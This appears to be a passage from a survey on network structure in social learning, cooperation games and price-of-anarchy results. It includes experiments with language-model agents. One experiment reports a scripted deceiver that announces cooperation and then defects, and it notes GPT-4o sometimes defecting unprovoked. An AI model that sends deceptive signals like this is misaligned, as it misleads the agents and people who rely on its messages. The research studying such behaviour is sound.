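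With *k* signals, the expected payoff is ψ − 1/(ρ + ρ̄*k*), where ψ is a constant, ρ measures how much agents know at the start, and ρ̄ measures how precise each signal is. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that each agent acts as soon as it has enough signals, and that this threshold depends on the agent's position and on how many rounds have passed.

Suppose ψ, ρ and ρ̄ are all 1 and each round of waiting reduces a payoff by a fifth. An agent who acts at once gets 0.50. On a ring of 100, an agent has three signals after one round, which are worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and five after two rounds, which are worth 0.64 × 0.83 = 0.53. Everyone therefore acts after one round, however long the ring is, and each agent misses 97 of the 100 signals. On a star of 100, a leaf has only two signals after one round, but after two rounds it has received all 100 through the centre. These are worth 0.64 × 0.99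 = 0.63, so the leaves wait two rounds. They do slightly better than agents on the ring and are far more accurate.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that in very large networks, nearly everyone makes the right choice if most agents are a few steps from a hub that collects a lot of information, or from a well-connected agent close to such a hub. Under a mild extra assumption, this condition is also necessary. Without hubs, many agents act too soon, and once they act, they stop passing new signals to the agents who receive information through them. Agents ignore this harm to others, so the group's welfare can fall below its maximum.

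The paper first assumes that agents communicate honestly, then examines whether they would choose to. An agent might misreport its signals to make a neighbour wait longer and collect more information to pass on. But honesty is an equilibrium whenever it would lead nearly everyone to the right choice. The model leaves out any conflict of interest between hubs and the agents who depend on them. In Galeotti and colleagues' model, such conflicts stop messages from being credible.

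### Messages between AI agents

Experiments with AI agents have begun to vary who sees whose messages. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had groups of four language models play a Stag Hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. Anyone who hunts a hare gets 3, and a stag hunter gets nothing if any other player hunts a hare. Before choosing, each player sends one word to the others. The researchers told the models to maximize their own scores and ran 20 five-round games under each set of conditions. In an earlier experiment that they build on, one-word messages had raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent.

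In the main group (Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3), all four hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. The researchers then replaced one player with a program that always sent the word "stag" but hunted a hare. The other three hunted the stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and still 38 per cent in the fifth, although the hunt could never succeed. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually didn't. Models that didn't switch for good earned 0.45 per round, compared with 2.42 for those that did.

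The deceiver gained nothing by misleading the others, since a hare is worth 3 whatever they do, and all four players would do best if everyone hunted the stag. The experiment therefore shows how these models respond to sabotage, but it doesn't test the conflict of interest that makes messages unreliable in the theory.

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who saw whose messages in games with no deceiver. The instructions described the restriction in one version but didn't mention it in the other. The table shows how often all four players hunted the stag.

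| Whose words a player saw | Instructions described the restriction | Instructions did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The centre's, or everyone's for the centre (star) | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that the models' reasoning about hidden messages destroyed cooperation, since losing the messages did little harm by itself. But the two versions differed in other ways. The first told players to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The second also left out the number of players and hid what unseen players had done in earlier rounds, so a model might not have known that unseen players existed. Even when players could see every message, cooperation was 30 points higher in the second version. Small changes to the instructions can therefore matter more than the network, and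 it remains unclear how much the network matters under neutral instructions.

A deceiver seems to do more harm at the centre of a star. Honest players hunted the stag 13 per cent of the time when the centre was deceptive, 28 per cent when a leaf was, and 24 per cent when there was no deceiver, so only the deceptive centre made things worse. The game also exaggerates the effect of any single player, because one player hunting a hare is enough to ruin the stag hunt. When the researchers replaced some of the models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or changed the group size, one deceiver still ended cooperation, as the rules guarantee. GPT-4o sometimes hunted hares from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. Five of the six models date from 2024.

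### Why choices reveal too little

Agents also learn from what their neighbours do. Choices are harder to fake than messages, because a misleading choice leaves the agent worse off. But choices often reveal little, because an agent picks whatever is best for itself given what it knows, and gains nothing when others learn from its choice.

Suppose that one of two options, A or B, is right, and each agent has a private signal that is correct 70 per cent of the time. Agents choose one after another, and everyone sees all earlier choices. If the first two choose A, the third should choose A even if its own signal points to B, because the first two agents' signals outweigh its own, making A right with probability 0.7. It would choose A whatever its signal was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth is then in the same position, and so is everyone after it. If agents with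 evenly balanced evidence follow their own signals, the whole group settles on the wrong option 16 per cent of the time, however many agents there are.

If the first fifty agents had all followed their own signals, everyone after them would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But in this case, following its own signal would lower the third agent's probability of being right from 0.7 to 0.3, and only the other agents would benefit.

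Agents who meet repeatedly have a reason to choose an option that looks worse, because doing so may lead their neighbours to reveal more later. But they do this only for their own future benefit, so they still ignore what their choices are worth to others.

### The egalitarian condition

In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) ask on which networks such agents still find the truth. Each agent receives one signal at the start. In every later period it chooses one of two options and sees what its neighbours chose before, but it never learns whether it was right. Their example is parents deciding whether to put a baby to sleep on its back or stomach. The parents can see what other parents do, but not how their choice affects their own child's health.

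In this model, links may run one way, so that one agent observes another without being observed. A network is egalitarian if it meets two conditions:

1. No agent observes more than *d* others.
2. If one agent observes another, a chain of at most *L* observation links leads back from the observed agent to the observer.

Mossel and colleagues prove that for any fixed *d* and *L*, the probability that all agents eventually make the right choice approaches 1 as a connected egalitarian network grows. This holds in every equilibrium and for any discount factor, even if the signals are weak.

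The reasoning is easiest to follow on an endless grid where everyone has four neighbours. By a separate theorem, all agents eventually agree. Suppose that nearly every agent has settled on its final choice by period *T*. News travels one link per period, so two agents more than 2*T* links apart have no evidence in common at that point. Given which option is right, their choices are independent, yet they almost always match. This is possible only if, given the truth, everyone is nearly certain to settle on one particular option. Because the signals favour the truth, that option is the right one.

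The theorem fails when everyone observes a few agents who observe hardly anyone else. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from earlier work, the members of a small "royal family" all observe one another, and the whole public observes them. Members of the public also observe their next-door neighbours, and one royal observes one member of the public. This network breaks the second condition because the chain of observation from a royal back to most of the public is very long.

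Suppose there are four royals and each signal is correct 70 per cent of the time. With probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, all four royals start out wrong. Each member of the public then sees all four choose the wrong option. Even if an agent's own signal and both neighbours' choices favour the right option, they are outnumbered four to three, so agents who consider only the current period copy the royals. From then on their choices reveal nothing about their signals. A public of a million stays wrong, even though its combined signals would almost certainly have identified the right option. The probability of this doesn't fall as the public grows.

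The second condition isn't enough by itself. In another example, all links run both ways, but a "mad king" observes an unlimited number of people who see only him. He is also linked to a small, well-informed group. In the equilibrium that Mossel and colleagues construct, the people all pick the same option at first, whatever their signals, so the information in those signals is lost. They do this because the king would make an uninformative choice for ever if anyone deviated, and they want to keep learning from him. Agents who didn't care about the future would ignore this threat and learn the truth on this network, so patience makes the group less accurate. Mossel and colleagues couldn't establish whether the king would want to carry out the threat.

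In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, hubs make learning possible by collecting signals and passing them on with their sources. Hubs can prevent learning here, because a royal passes on only its choice, and once the public follows that choice, nobody learns what the public knew. The egalitarian condition guarantees learning but isn't necessary for it. A large clique breaks the first condition because everyone observes everyone else, yet agents who follow their signals in the first period reveal nearly all the evidence at once. Mossel and colleagues say they are far from fully describing the networks on which learning fails.

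### A limit on the speed of learning

Agents who receive new signals in every period eventually learn the truth on any connected network, but their speed depends on what they observe. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, measure this speed by a rate *r*, where the probability of a mistake in a late period *t* is about e⁻ʳᵗ. If *n* agents could see one another's signals, they would learn *n* times as fast as a lone agent. Huang and colleagues prove that when agents see only their neighbours' choices, the rate never exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of the network, the number of agents or their patience.

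The limit is twice the strength of the strongest possible signal, where strength is the logarithm of how many times likelier a signal is under one state of the world than under another. If signals are correct 90 per cent of the time, this ratio is 9 and the limit is 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, compared with a rate of about 0.51 for a lone agent. Ten agents who pooled their signals would therefore learn faster than a thousand who only watch each other, and the thousand waste at least 99 per cent of their information.

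For signals that are correct 70 per cent of the time, the same formulas give a limit of 1.69 on the group's learning rate and a rate of 0.087 for a lone agent, so the group can learn at most about 19 times as fast as one agent. With weaker signals, watching others may help more, because an agent needs more evidence before it ignores its own signals.

The proof works by contradiction. All agents on a connected network must learn at the same rate, because anyone who learned more slowly could copy a faster neighbour. If that rate were above the limit, neighbours' choices would soon be so reliable that agents would ignore their own signals, however strongly these pointed the other way. But then no choice would contain any new evidence, and the agents couldn't keep learning that fast.

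The limit concerns the long run, but Huang and colleagues also calculated results for the first ten periods. In each of those periods, agents on a long line who cared only about the current period did worse than a group of five who shared their signals.

More cooperation among agents would not entirely solve the problem. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves that, for any network and any strategies, some agent learns no faster than a limit that depends only on the signals. Coordination still helps, because on any sufficiently large connected network some strategies let every agent learn faster than it would alone. Some of the loss therefore comes from self-interest, and some from having to communicate through choices that must themselves be mostly right.

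### What people do in the laboratory

These theories assume that agents weigh evidence perfectly. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) reports the results of 410 games played by groups of 18 people on seven networks. A computer picked white or blue at random, and each participant received a private signal that was correct 70 per cent of the time. Participants guessed the colour round after round, seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses, until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round paid $20 and a wrong one $5, so nobody could gain by misleading others.

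In theory, participants in a clique should know by the second round which colour most signals favour, because the first guesses reveal all 18 signals. In a star, or any network in which one person is linked to everybody, this should take three rounds, because the person at the centre sees all the first guesses and the others can then copy that person's second guess. In practice the clique did best, and most participants ended up with the wrong colour in only one of 46 games. But when the signals weren't weak, the number of mistaken participants fell by only about half by the second round, and few corrected themselves later.

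The networks with a centre did about as well as the clique when the signals were almost evenly split, but only the clique did better when most signals were correct. Two kinds of mistake explain this difference. In the first round, 92 per cent of guesses matched the participant's own signal, as they should. But in the second round, people in the minority among those they could see often stuck with their guess. In the clique 62 per cent of them switched, compared with only 48 per cent among the centres of stars. The second mistake was that leaves whose guess differed from the centre's in the second round followed the centre only 46 per cent of the time.

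Leaves have some reason to be wary of copying a centre that may be sticking to its own signal, but Agranov and colleagues find that they copy too rarely for this to be the whole explanation. To test whether distrust was to blame, they used a network in which nine people form a clique and the other nine are linked only to one of its members. In a new version of the game, this central person received no signal, and everyone knew it. This eliminated more than 70 per cent of the errors that centres in the minority had made. The others also copied the centre more often, and the group did better.

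Networks made of tight clusters showed the opposite pattern. They matched the clique when most signals were correct but often failed when the signals were almost evenly split. On some of them, even perfect reasoning can fail. In one, each member of a clique of nine is linked to one outsider of their own. If six of the nine receive white signals and the other twelve people in the group receive blue ones, each clique member sees six white guesses and four blue. The whole clique settles on white and the outsiders copy it, so everyone is wrong even though two thirds of the signals were blue. This milder case of the royal family had a 2.4 per cent chance of occurring in the experiment.

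The participants' main mistake was to give their own signals too much weight, whereas rational agents in the theory give theirs too little for the good of the group. This helped nobody in the game, because each person had only one signal and had usually revealed it in the first round. If people kept receiving new signals, as in Huang and colleagues' model, the same tendency might keep giving their neighbours new evidence, but the experiment didn't test this.

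## Seeing what others do

In the laboratory game, people watched their neighbours' guesses because each guess said something about a private signal. Agents also watch each other to avoid doing the same job twice, or to check that others are doing their share. To isolate the effect of sight, several recent studies keep payoffs fixed and change only who can observe whom. A link then runs one way, from the observer to the agent it observes, and carries nothing except that agent's choices. (The worked figures below are original calculations, except where a source is named.)

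### What full sight guarantees

Suppose that inspectors each choose a site to visit, and that a fault is worth the same to the group whether one inspector finds it or five do. This is an example of a valid utility game, a class that Vetta defined in 2002. In the version used here, such games meet three conditions:

1. One more choice never lowers welfare, and it adds less the more the others already cover.
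2. Each agent's payoff is at least what its choice adds to welfare, given the others' choices.
3. The payoffs add up to no more than welfare.

*Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) restates Vetta's theorem that every Nash equilibrium of a submodular utility system reaches at least half of the optimal welfare. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 2, regardless of the number of agents.

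Two inspectors are enough to reach this limit. One can visit site X or site Y, each worth 1, and the other can visit only X or stay at home. Each inspector's payoff is the value its visit adds. If the first goes to X, the second can add no value and stays at home. The first gains nothing by moving to Y, which is worth the same, so this is an equilibrium with a welfare of 1. The optimum is 2, reached when the first visits Y and the second visits X.

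### When some choices are hidden

Vetta's theorem assumes that every agent knows what all the others have chosen. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, drop this assumption. An agent in their model works out its payoff as if the agents it can't see were absent. They divide the agents into information groups, where two agents belong to the same group if they observe each other and exactly the same other agents. If there is at least one link, the price of anarchy is 1 plus the number of groups. (Grimsman and colleagues, like most researchers on these games, print the reciprocal, so their 1/5 is a price of anarchy of 5 here.)

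The bound comes from adding up what each agent thinks it could gain. Let *W* be welfare at an equilibrium. The optimum exceeds *W* by at most the sum of what each agent would add by switching to its optimal choice. An agent that sees only some of the others can overestimate what it would add, because it overlooks overlaps, but it can't underestimate it. Since it prefers its current choice, the payoff it calculates for that choice is at least as large as what it would add by switching. By the third condition, these payoffs add up to at most *W* among agents who see the same choices. The optimum therefore exceeds *W* by at most *W* times the number of information groups.

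A clique forms a single group, which gives Vetta's limit of 2 on the price of anarchy. A clique of four agents has twelve one-way links. Removing one splits the agents into two groups. Grimsman and colleagues show that removing three well-chosen links leaves every agent in its own group, which raises the price of anarchy to 5. With *n* agents, removing *n* − 1 well-chosen links is enough to raise it from 2 to *n* + 1.

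The table applies their results to the four-agent networks from earlier sections, with sight running both ways along every link.

| Network of four agents | Links | Information groups | Price of anarchy, any payoffs that meet the conditions | Price of anarchy if each agent gets what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Star | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ring | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
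| Ring with one diagonal | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Clique | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two separate pairs of agents have a better guarantee than a ring with twice as many links. The partners in a pair see the same things, so they can't both claim credit for the same find. On the ring, each agent sees a different part of the group, so several may each believe they deserve the credit.

The last column uses a stronger result for payoffs that never rise when an agent sees more of the others, such as payoffs equal to the value each agent adds. The price of anarchy then depends mainly on the size of the largest set of agents in which no two see each other. On the star, the three leaves might all visit the same site, worth 1, when each could have visited a different site of its own, also worth 1. If the centre can visit only the site where the leaves already are, it stays at home. Welfare is then 1, while the optimum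 is 4.

A planner who can choose the payoff rule may do better. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) studies games in which each agent covers a set of sites and a site counts once, however many agents cover it. When all agents see each other, the best rule gives a price of anarchy of 1.58. If even one agent can't see one of the others, no rule can bring it below 2, whatever the size of the group. Rewarding agents for what they add keeps it at 2 even with more missing links, provided at least one agent in every pair sees the other, as when agents choose in turn and see all earlier choices.

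Agents who see nobody do more damage. If the rest of the group can see them, *k* such agents raise the best possible price of anarchy to *k* + 1, up to a maximum of *n*, the size of the group. Three such agents in a group of ten therefore raise it to 4.

Singh and Brown also study the opposite case, in which each additional agent at a site adds at least as much as the one before. Suppose *j* agents at the same site produce *j*², so four agents produce 16 together and a total of 4 at separate sites. The best possible price of anarchy is then 4 on every network, whether agents see none of the others or all of them. If each agent has its own site that looks as good as the shared one, no agent gains by moving to the shared site alone, even if it can see the others.

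### The least sight that is enough

A group may need very few of the possible links between its agents. Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, give a method for finding the necessary ones when each agent covers one task and its payoff is the value it adds. They assume that the agents could all cover different tasks and that no agent has two tasks of equal value to choose from.

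The method starts from an equilibrium in which all agents can observe each other and each would lose by switching. It then lets agent *i* observe agent *j* only if *i* could do *j*'s task and that task is worth more than *i*'s own. Each link removes one reason to switch, because the observer can see that somebody has already taken the better task. Collins and colleagues prove that the starting equilibrium is the only one on the resulting network, so the price of anarchy is no higher than when all agents can observe each other. If any of these links is missing, that equilibrium disappears. The method takes milliseconds for 1,000 agents on an ordinary desktop computer.

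In one example, four tasks are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and agents 1 to 4 take them in that order. Every agent can do every task, except that agent 4 can't do the one worth 0.8. Agent 2 needs to see agent 1, agent 3 needs to see agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 needs to see agents 1 and 3. These five links, out of twelve possible, are enough to reach the maximum total value of 3.

Adding a link can lower welfare as much as removing one. If agent 2 can't see agent 1, both take the task worth 0.9, agents 3 and 4 take the next two, and welfare is 2.4. If all five links stay and agent 2 can also see agent 3, these two agents might swap tasks, leaving agent 2 with the task worth 0.7. Agent 4 can't see agent 2, so it takes that task too, nobody does the last task, and welfare is again 2.4. Welfare returns to the optimum when every agent can see all the others. Some networks have no equilibrium.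 For example, if three agents in a loop each watch only the next one, and each takes the best task unless the agent it watches has taken it, one of them always wants to switch.

Welfare can be higher when some agents can't see what others choose. Suppose agent 1 can do task A, worth 1, or task B, worth 0.99, while agent 2 can do task A or task C, worth 0.01. If both agents see each other's choices, agent 1 might take A and leave agent 2 with C, for a welfare of 1.01. If only agent 1 can see the other's choice, agent 2 always takes A and agent 1 takes B, for a welfare of 1.99. A planner who starts the method from the optimal assignment always gets a price of anarchy of 1.

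### Why more sight can do harm

Extra information can only help a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. In a group it can hurt, because what one agent knows changes what the others can expect from it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic example of insurance. Two farmers who know that one of them will lose the harvest, but not which one, will agree to share whatever they have. If they find out who will lose before they make the agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. If a harvest is worth 4 and each farmer's payoff is the square root of what they end up with, their payoffs total 2.83 when they share and 2 when they find out first.

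Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later showed that public information can do harm for another reason. People who want both to be right and to act like everyone else rely too heavily on a public signal, because it helps them predict what others will do as well as judge what is true, so an error in the signal misleads everyone at once.

Seeing others' choices can also keep a group in a bad equilibrium. In the first section's cost-sharing example, *k* users each paid 1 for a share of a connection costing *k*, although a connection costing 1 was available. That equilibrium depends on each user seeing the others on the expensive connection. If the users choose in a fixed order and know only the earlier choices, the first takes the cheap connection and everyone follows. *When ignorance helps* (Flammini, 2010) shows that limiting knowledge in this way works for a class of cost-sharing games. With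 full knowledge, the price of anarchy can be as high as the number of players, but every such game has a one-way arrangement of who knows whose choice that brings it below 4.

### Ten AI agents and six games

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested how observing other agents affects ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight language model from 2024. The copies played six games of 20 rounds each. After each round, every agent received a summary of how the whole group had done, such as total contributions, but no details about any other agent. A manager also added between 0 and 90 one-way observation links at random (90 is the maximum for ten agents). Each link showed one agent another agent's past actions but not its earnings. The links stayed the same from the second round on, and the agents couldn't send messages.

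Ilami and Heydari ran every game 12 times at each of seven numbers of links. Including the tests of network shape and timing, they did 1,080 runs. The table shows average welfare over the 20 rounds, discounted by 5 per cent per round.

| Game | Choice in each round | Welfare, no links | Welfare, all 90 links | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option | Take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an option that turns out to give 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,053 |
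| Number guessing | Pick numbers that should add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt the stag for 20, or nothing unless all ten do, or take a sure 12 | 2,082 | 2,408 | 2,566 |
| Public good | Keep up to 20 tokens, or contribute them for 0.5 each to every agent | 9,299 | 5,514 | 12,830 |
| Public good with a threshold | Contribute tokens that earn nothing until the total reaches 800, then 400 per round for the group | 3,628 | 2,793 | at least 5,470 |
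| Crowded bar | Go to the bar for 10, or −2 if seven or more go, or stay at home for 1 | 192 | 125 | 821 |

Ilami and Heydari classify the first three games as ones in which attractive choices also benefit the group. More links raised welfare in the unknown-option and number-guessing games, and the average error in number guessing fell from 67 to 44. In the stag hunt, agents already coordinated well, and more links made no clear difference.

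In the last three games, where a choice that suits one agent can harm the others, welfare was 23 to 41 per cent lower with all 90 links than with none. Welfare in the public goods game was highest with no links or very few. The welfare figures for that game imply that the average contribution, weighted towards early rounds, fell from about 13 tokens to 6 as links were added. In the threshold game, welfare dropped to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and then fell to its lowest point at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing what others did helped the agents reach the threshold together, but also spread free-riding.

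The researchers explain the whole pattern by saying that agents respond to those they can see, so whatever behaviour is common spreads. In the public goods game, an agent raised its contribution by about 0.38 tokens for each extra token that the agents it observed had contributed on average in the previous round, and it hardly responded to the agents it couldn't see. In the crowded bar, however, agents did the opposite of what they saw.

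But copying alone can't explain the fall in contributions. If ten agents all see each other and each moves towards the group's average, the decreases cancel the increases and the total stays the same. Contributions fall only if agents follow low contributors more readily than high ones, or if seeing individual choices changes how they think about the game. The measured response is an average, so it can't show which of these happened.

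The theory of repeated games doesn't predict the fall either. Even without links, everyone learned the total contribution after each round, so the agents could have punished free-riding by stopping their own contributions. If all contribute everything, an agent that keeps its tokens gains 10 once, then loses 80 in every later round because the others stop contributing. In a game with no known end, that threat deters free-riding for any discount factor above about 0.11, with or without links.

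### Who watches whom

Ilami and Heydari also compared four networks, each with 40 one-way links. The first had a few hubs with many links, and in the second every agent had the same number. The third was well mixed, with no separate clusters, and the fourth consisted of two clusters of five agents joined by a single bridge.

These networks differ in their spectral gap, which measures how fast differences between agents fade if each keeps moving to the average of those it observes. The gap is the difference between the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averaging weights, which is 1, and the second-largest. If the gap is 0.4, the most persistent difference shrinks by 40 per cent per round. The network of two clusters has a gap of only 0.07, because agents within a cluster soon agree but information crosses the bridge between them slowly. A difference between the clusters takes nearly ten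 rounds to halve, compared with one or two rounds on the other networks.

| Network with 40 observation links | Spectral gap | Public good | Public good with a threshold | Crowded bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Same number of links for everyone | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Well mixed | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Two clusters and a bridge | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

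The two clusters had the lowest welfare in all three games, 13 to 33 per cent below the best network. In the other three games, the differences were either under 2 per cent or small enough to be due to chance. This contrasts with models in which clusters protect cooperators because successful strategies spread to others.

Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into harmful behaviour that the other couldn't correct. Yet every agent heard the result for the whole group after each round, so the clusters weren't cut off from each other. The evidence for the ranking is also uneven. In the threshold game, the clusters did only 25 points worse than the network with equal links, which is well within the margin of error. The network with the largest spectral gap was never the best. Clustering, hubs and the spectral gap vary together across the four networks, and Ilami and Heydari don't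 claim to know which matters.

The whole experiment also used only one small model, 12 runs for each setting, and one game in which agents had to avoid doing the same thing. Ilami and Heydari adjusted the rules in pilot runs until information could make a difference, and the instructions for the bar game describe going to the bar as usually the better choice. The results therefore show that seeing what others do can cause harm among such agents, but not how often it would in other games or with stronger models. Changing when agents saw the information, while keeping the amount the same, had no effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

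### Conflicting interests or poor coordination

A group can fall short of the optimum because no equilibrium reaches it, or because the agents fail to find the equilibrium that does. The crowded bar is a case of poor coordination. If exactly six agents go, none of them wants to leave, and none of the four at home wants to join them, because a seventh visitor would make the bar crowded. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. Yet the agents always averaged less than a quarter of the best possible welfare, and when each could see what all the others did, they fared about as well as if everyone had stayed home. In the public goods game, by contrast, an agent earns more in any single round by keeping its tokens. But the agents were never instructed to maximize their own payoffs, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from self-interest.

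Tasks with a shared goal remove the conflict of interest. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) places between 4 and 16 copies of a language model on a sparse network, where they exchange messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds and then each give an answer. Depending on the task, the group has to elect one leader, agree on a value, form pairs, choose groups so that no neighbours share one, or choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end and none could be removed. A task counts as solved only if every agent's answer fits.

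The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved 26 per cent. Several models almost always agreed on a value, but choosing coordinators was much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and the other nine models at most 50 per cent. In a valid answer, the agents who aren't coordinators form a maximal independent set, like the contributors in a specialised equilibrium of the free-riding model. Most models therefore often failed to find even one such set, although the agents shared the goal of finding one.

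Grötschla and colleagues found that agents often agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. They also tended to accept wrong information from neighbours without questioning it. In larger groups, Gemini 2.0 Flash's results fell steadily, to near zero with 100 agents. Some of this decline follows from the scoring. If each agent independently had a 97 per cent chance of being right, all the agents in a group of 16 would be right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a group of 100.

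These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer tests have also found coordination failures without any conflict of interest. In the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents exchanged information actively but consistently failed to combine what they received. Groups where a leader emerged without instructions did worse on complex tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of language models earned about 6 per cent of the attainable total in both easy and hard settings. Losses this large can hide the effect of incentives, so a poor result on a sparse network does not by itself show that agents are free-riding.

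Agents may also fail because each relies on a different convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a game in which models could have earned a safe reward without any prior agreement, but some relied on arbitrary signals that their partners didn't understand. One failure involved Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) reports that when agents have time to develop conventions, the network and the length of the agents' memory together determine whether they settle on one convention or split into groups with different ones.

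Copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so each can work out much of what the others will do. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), copies that had the same information about their surroundings ranked their goals, exchanged the rankings once, and then usually resolved conflicts in compatible ways without further messages. Such agents therefore need fewer links to avoid duplicating work than the theory of hidden choices suggests.

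## Cooperation that spreads by imitation

The agents in most of the models so far work out what is best for them. People often do something simpler and copy an acquaintance who seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies populations of such imitators. It began in biology, where successful types spread because they leave more offspring, and the same mathematics describes habits that spread because others copy them. (The worked figures below are original calculations from the models' formulas, except where a source is named.)

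### What equilibrium means for imitators

Imitators never check whether they would gain by changing their choice, so they may not end up in a Nash equilibrium. They stop changing when everyone around them makes the same choice as they do, because they see nothing different to copy.

Most of this research uses the donation game. A cooperator loses *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. A defector does neither. On a ring with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each agent gets 4 per round if everyone cooperates and 0 if nobody does. In a single round, an agent that stops cooperating saves 2 and loses nothing, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. But a population of imitators can settle in either state. If everyone cooperates, there is no defector to copy, so cooperation lasts even though each agent could gain by defecting.

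The important question is therefore which state the population is likely to reach. Theorists start with one cooperator, placed at random among *N* − 1 defectors, and calculate the chance that the whole population ends up cooperating. If payoffs did not influence who copies whom, this chance would be 1/*N*. Selection favours cooperation if the chance is above 1/*N* and a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators is below 1/*N*.

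This standard is modest, since a lone cooperator in a group of 100 can meet it by succeeding 1.1 per cent of the time. Over a long time, though, if agents occasionally switch strategies by accident, equally often in both directions, a group that meets the standard spends more than half its time in full cooperation.

### The rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation in large networks where everyone has *k* neighbours if *b*/*c* > *k*. At each step in their main model, a random agent gives up its behaviour and copies one of its neighbours, with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. Fitness is a fixed baseline plus the payoff from the game. Biologists call this death–birth updating, because the agent in effect dies and a neighbour's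 offspring takes its place. The model also assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs are small compared with the baseline, so doing well in the game only slightly improves an agent's chance of being copied.

The ring shows why the rule holds. Descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken cluster, so behaviour can change only at the cluster's two borders. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs near a border are:

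| Position | Payoff | With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the cluster | 2*b* − 2*c* | 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | *b* − 2*c* | 1 |
| Defector at the border | *b* | 3 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 |

If the defector at the border reconsiders, it copies either the border cooperator, who has 1, or the next defector, who has 0, so it is slightly more likely to start cooperating than to keep defecting. If the border cooperator reconsiders, it copies either a cooperator with 4 or a defector with 3, so it is slightly more likely to keep cooperating. In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by *b* − 2*c*, so the cluster tends to grow when *b*/*c* is above 2. If *b* were 1.5, the difference would be −0.5 and the cluster would tend to shrink.

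The border defector earns 3 and the border cooperator earns 1, but this difference doesn't matter on the ring because no agent ever chooses between copying these two.

On networks with more neighbours, clusters break up into complicated shapes, so Ohtsuki and colleagues use an approximation based on how often neighbours behave alike. Suppose an agent reconsidering its behaviour has both a cooperator and a defector as neighbours. Because copying makes neighbours alike, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. The cooperator gains *b* from that extra neighbour, but helping all *k* of its own neighbours costs it *ck*. The agent is therefore more likely to copy the cooperator than the defector if *b* > *ck*.

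More links thus make full cooperation harder to reach, although they raise its payoff. If everybody cooperates, each agent gets *k*(*b* − *c*). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that is 4 with two neighbours and 8 with four, but selection favours cooperation only with two neighbours.

### How much depends on the details of copying

The threshold is higher if an agent that reconsiders may also keep its own behaviour, with a probability that depends on its own payoff. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that *b*/*c* must then exceed *k* + 2. On the ring the threshold rises from 2 to 4, because the border defector's own high payoff now makes it less likely to switch.

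Under another rule, birth–death updating, a more successful agent is more likely to be chosen to spread its behaviour, which then replaces that of a random neighbour. On the ring, the border cooperator now competes directly with the border defector, who has received its help and given none. Selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however large *b* is.

The size of the group matters as well. The formulas in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) give the exact threshold under death–birth updating on a regular network of *N* agents:

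*b*/*c* > (*N* − 2)/(*N*/*k* − 2).

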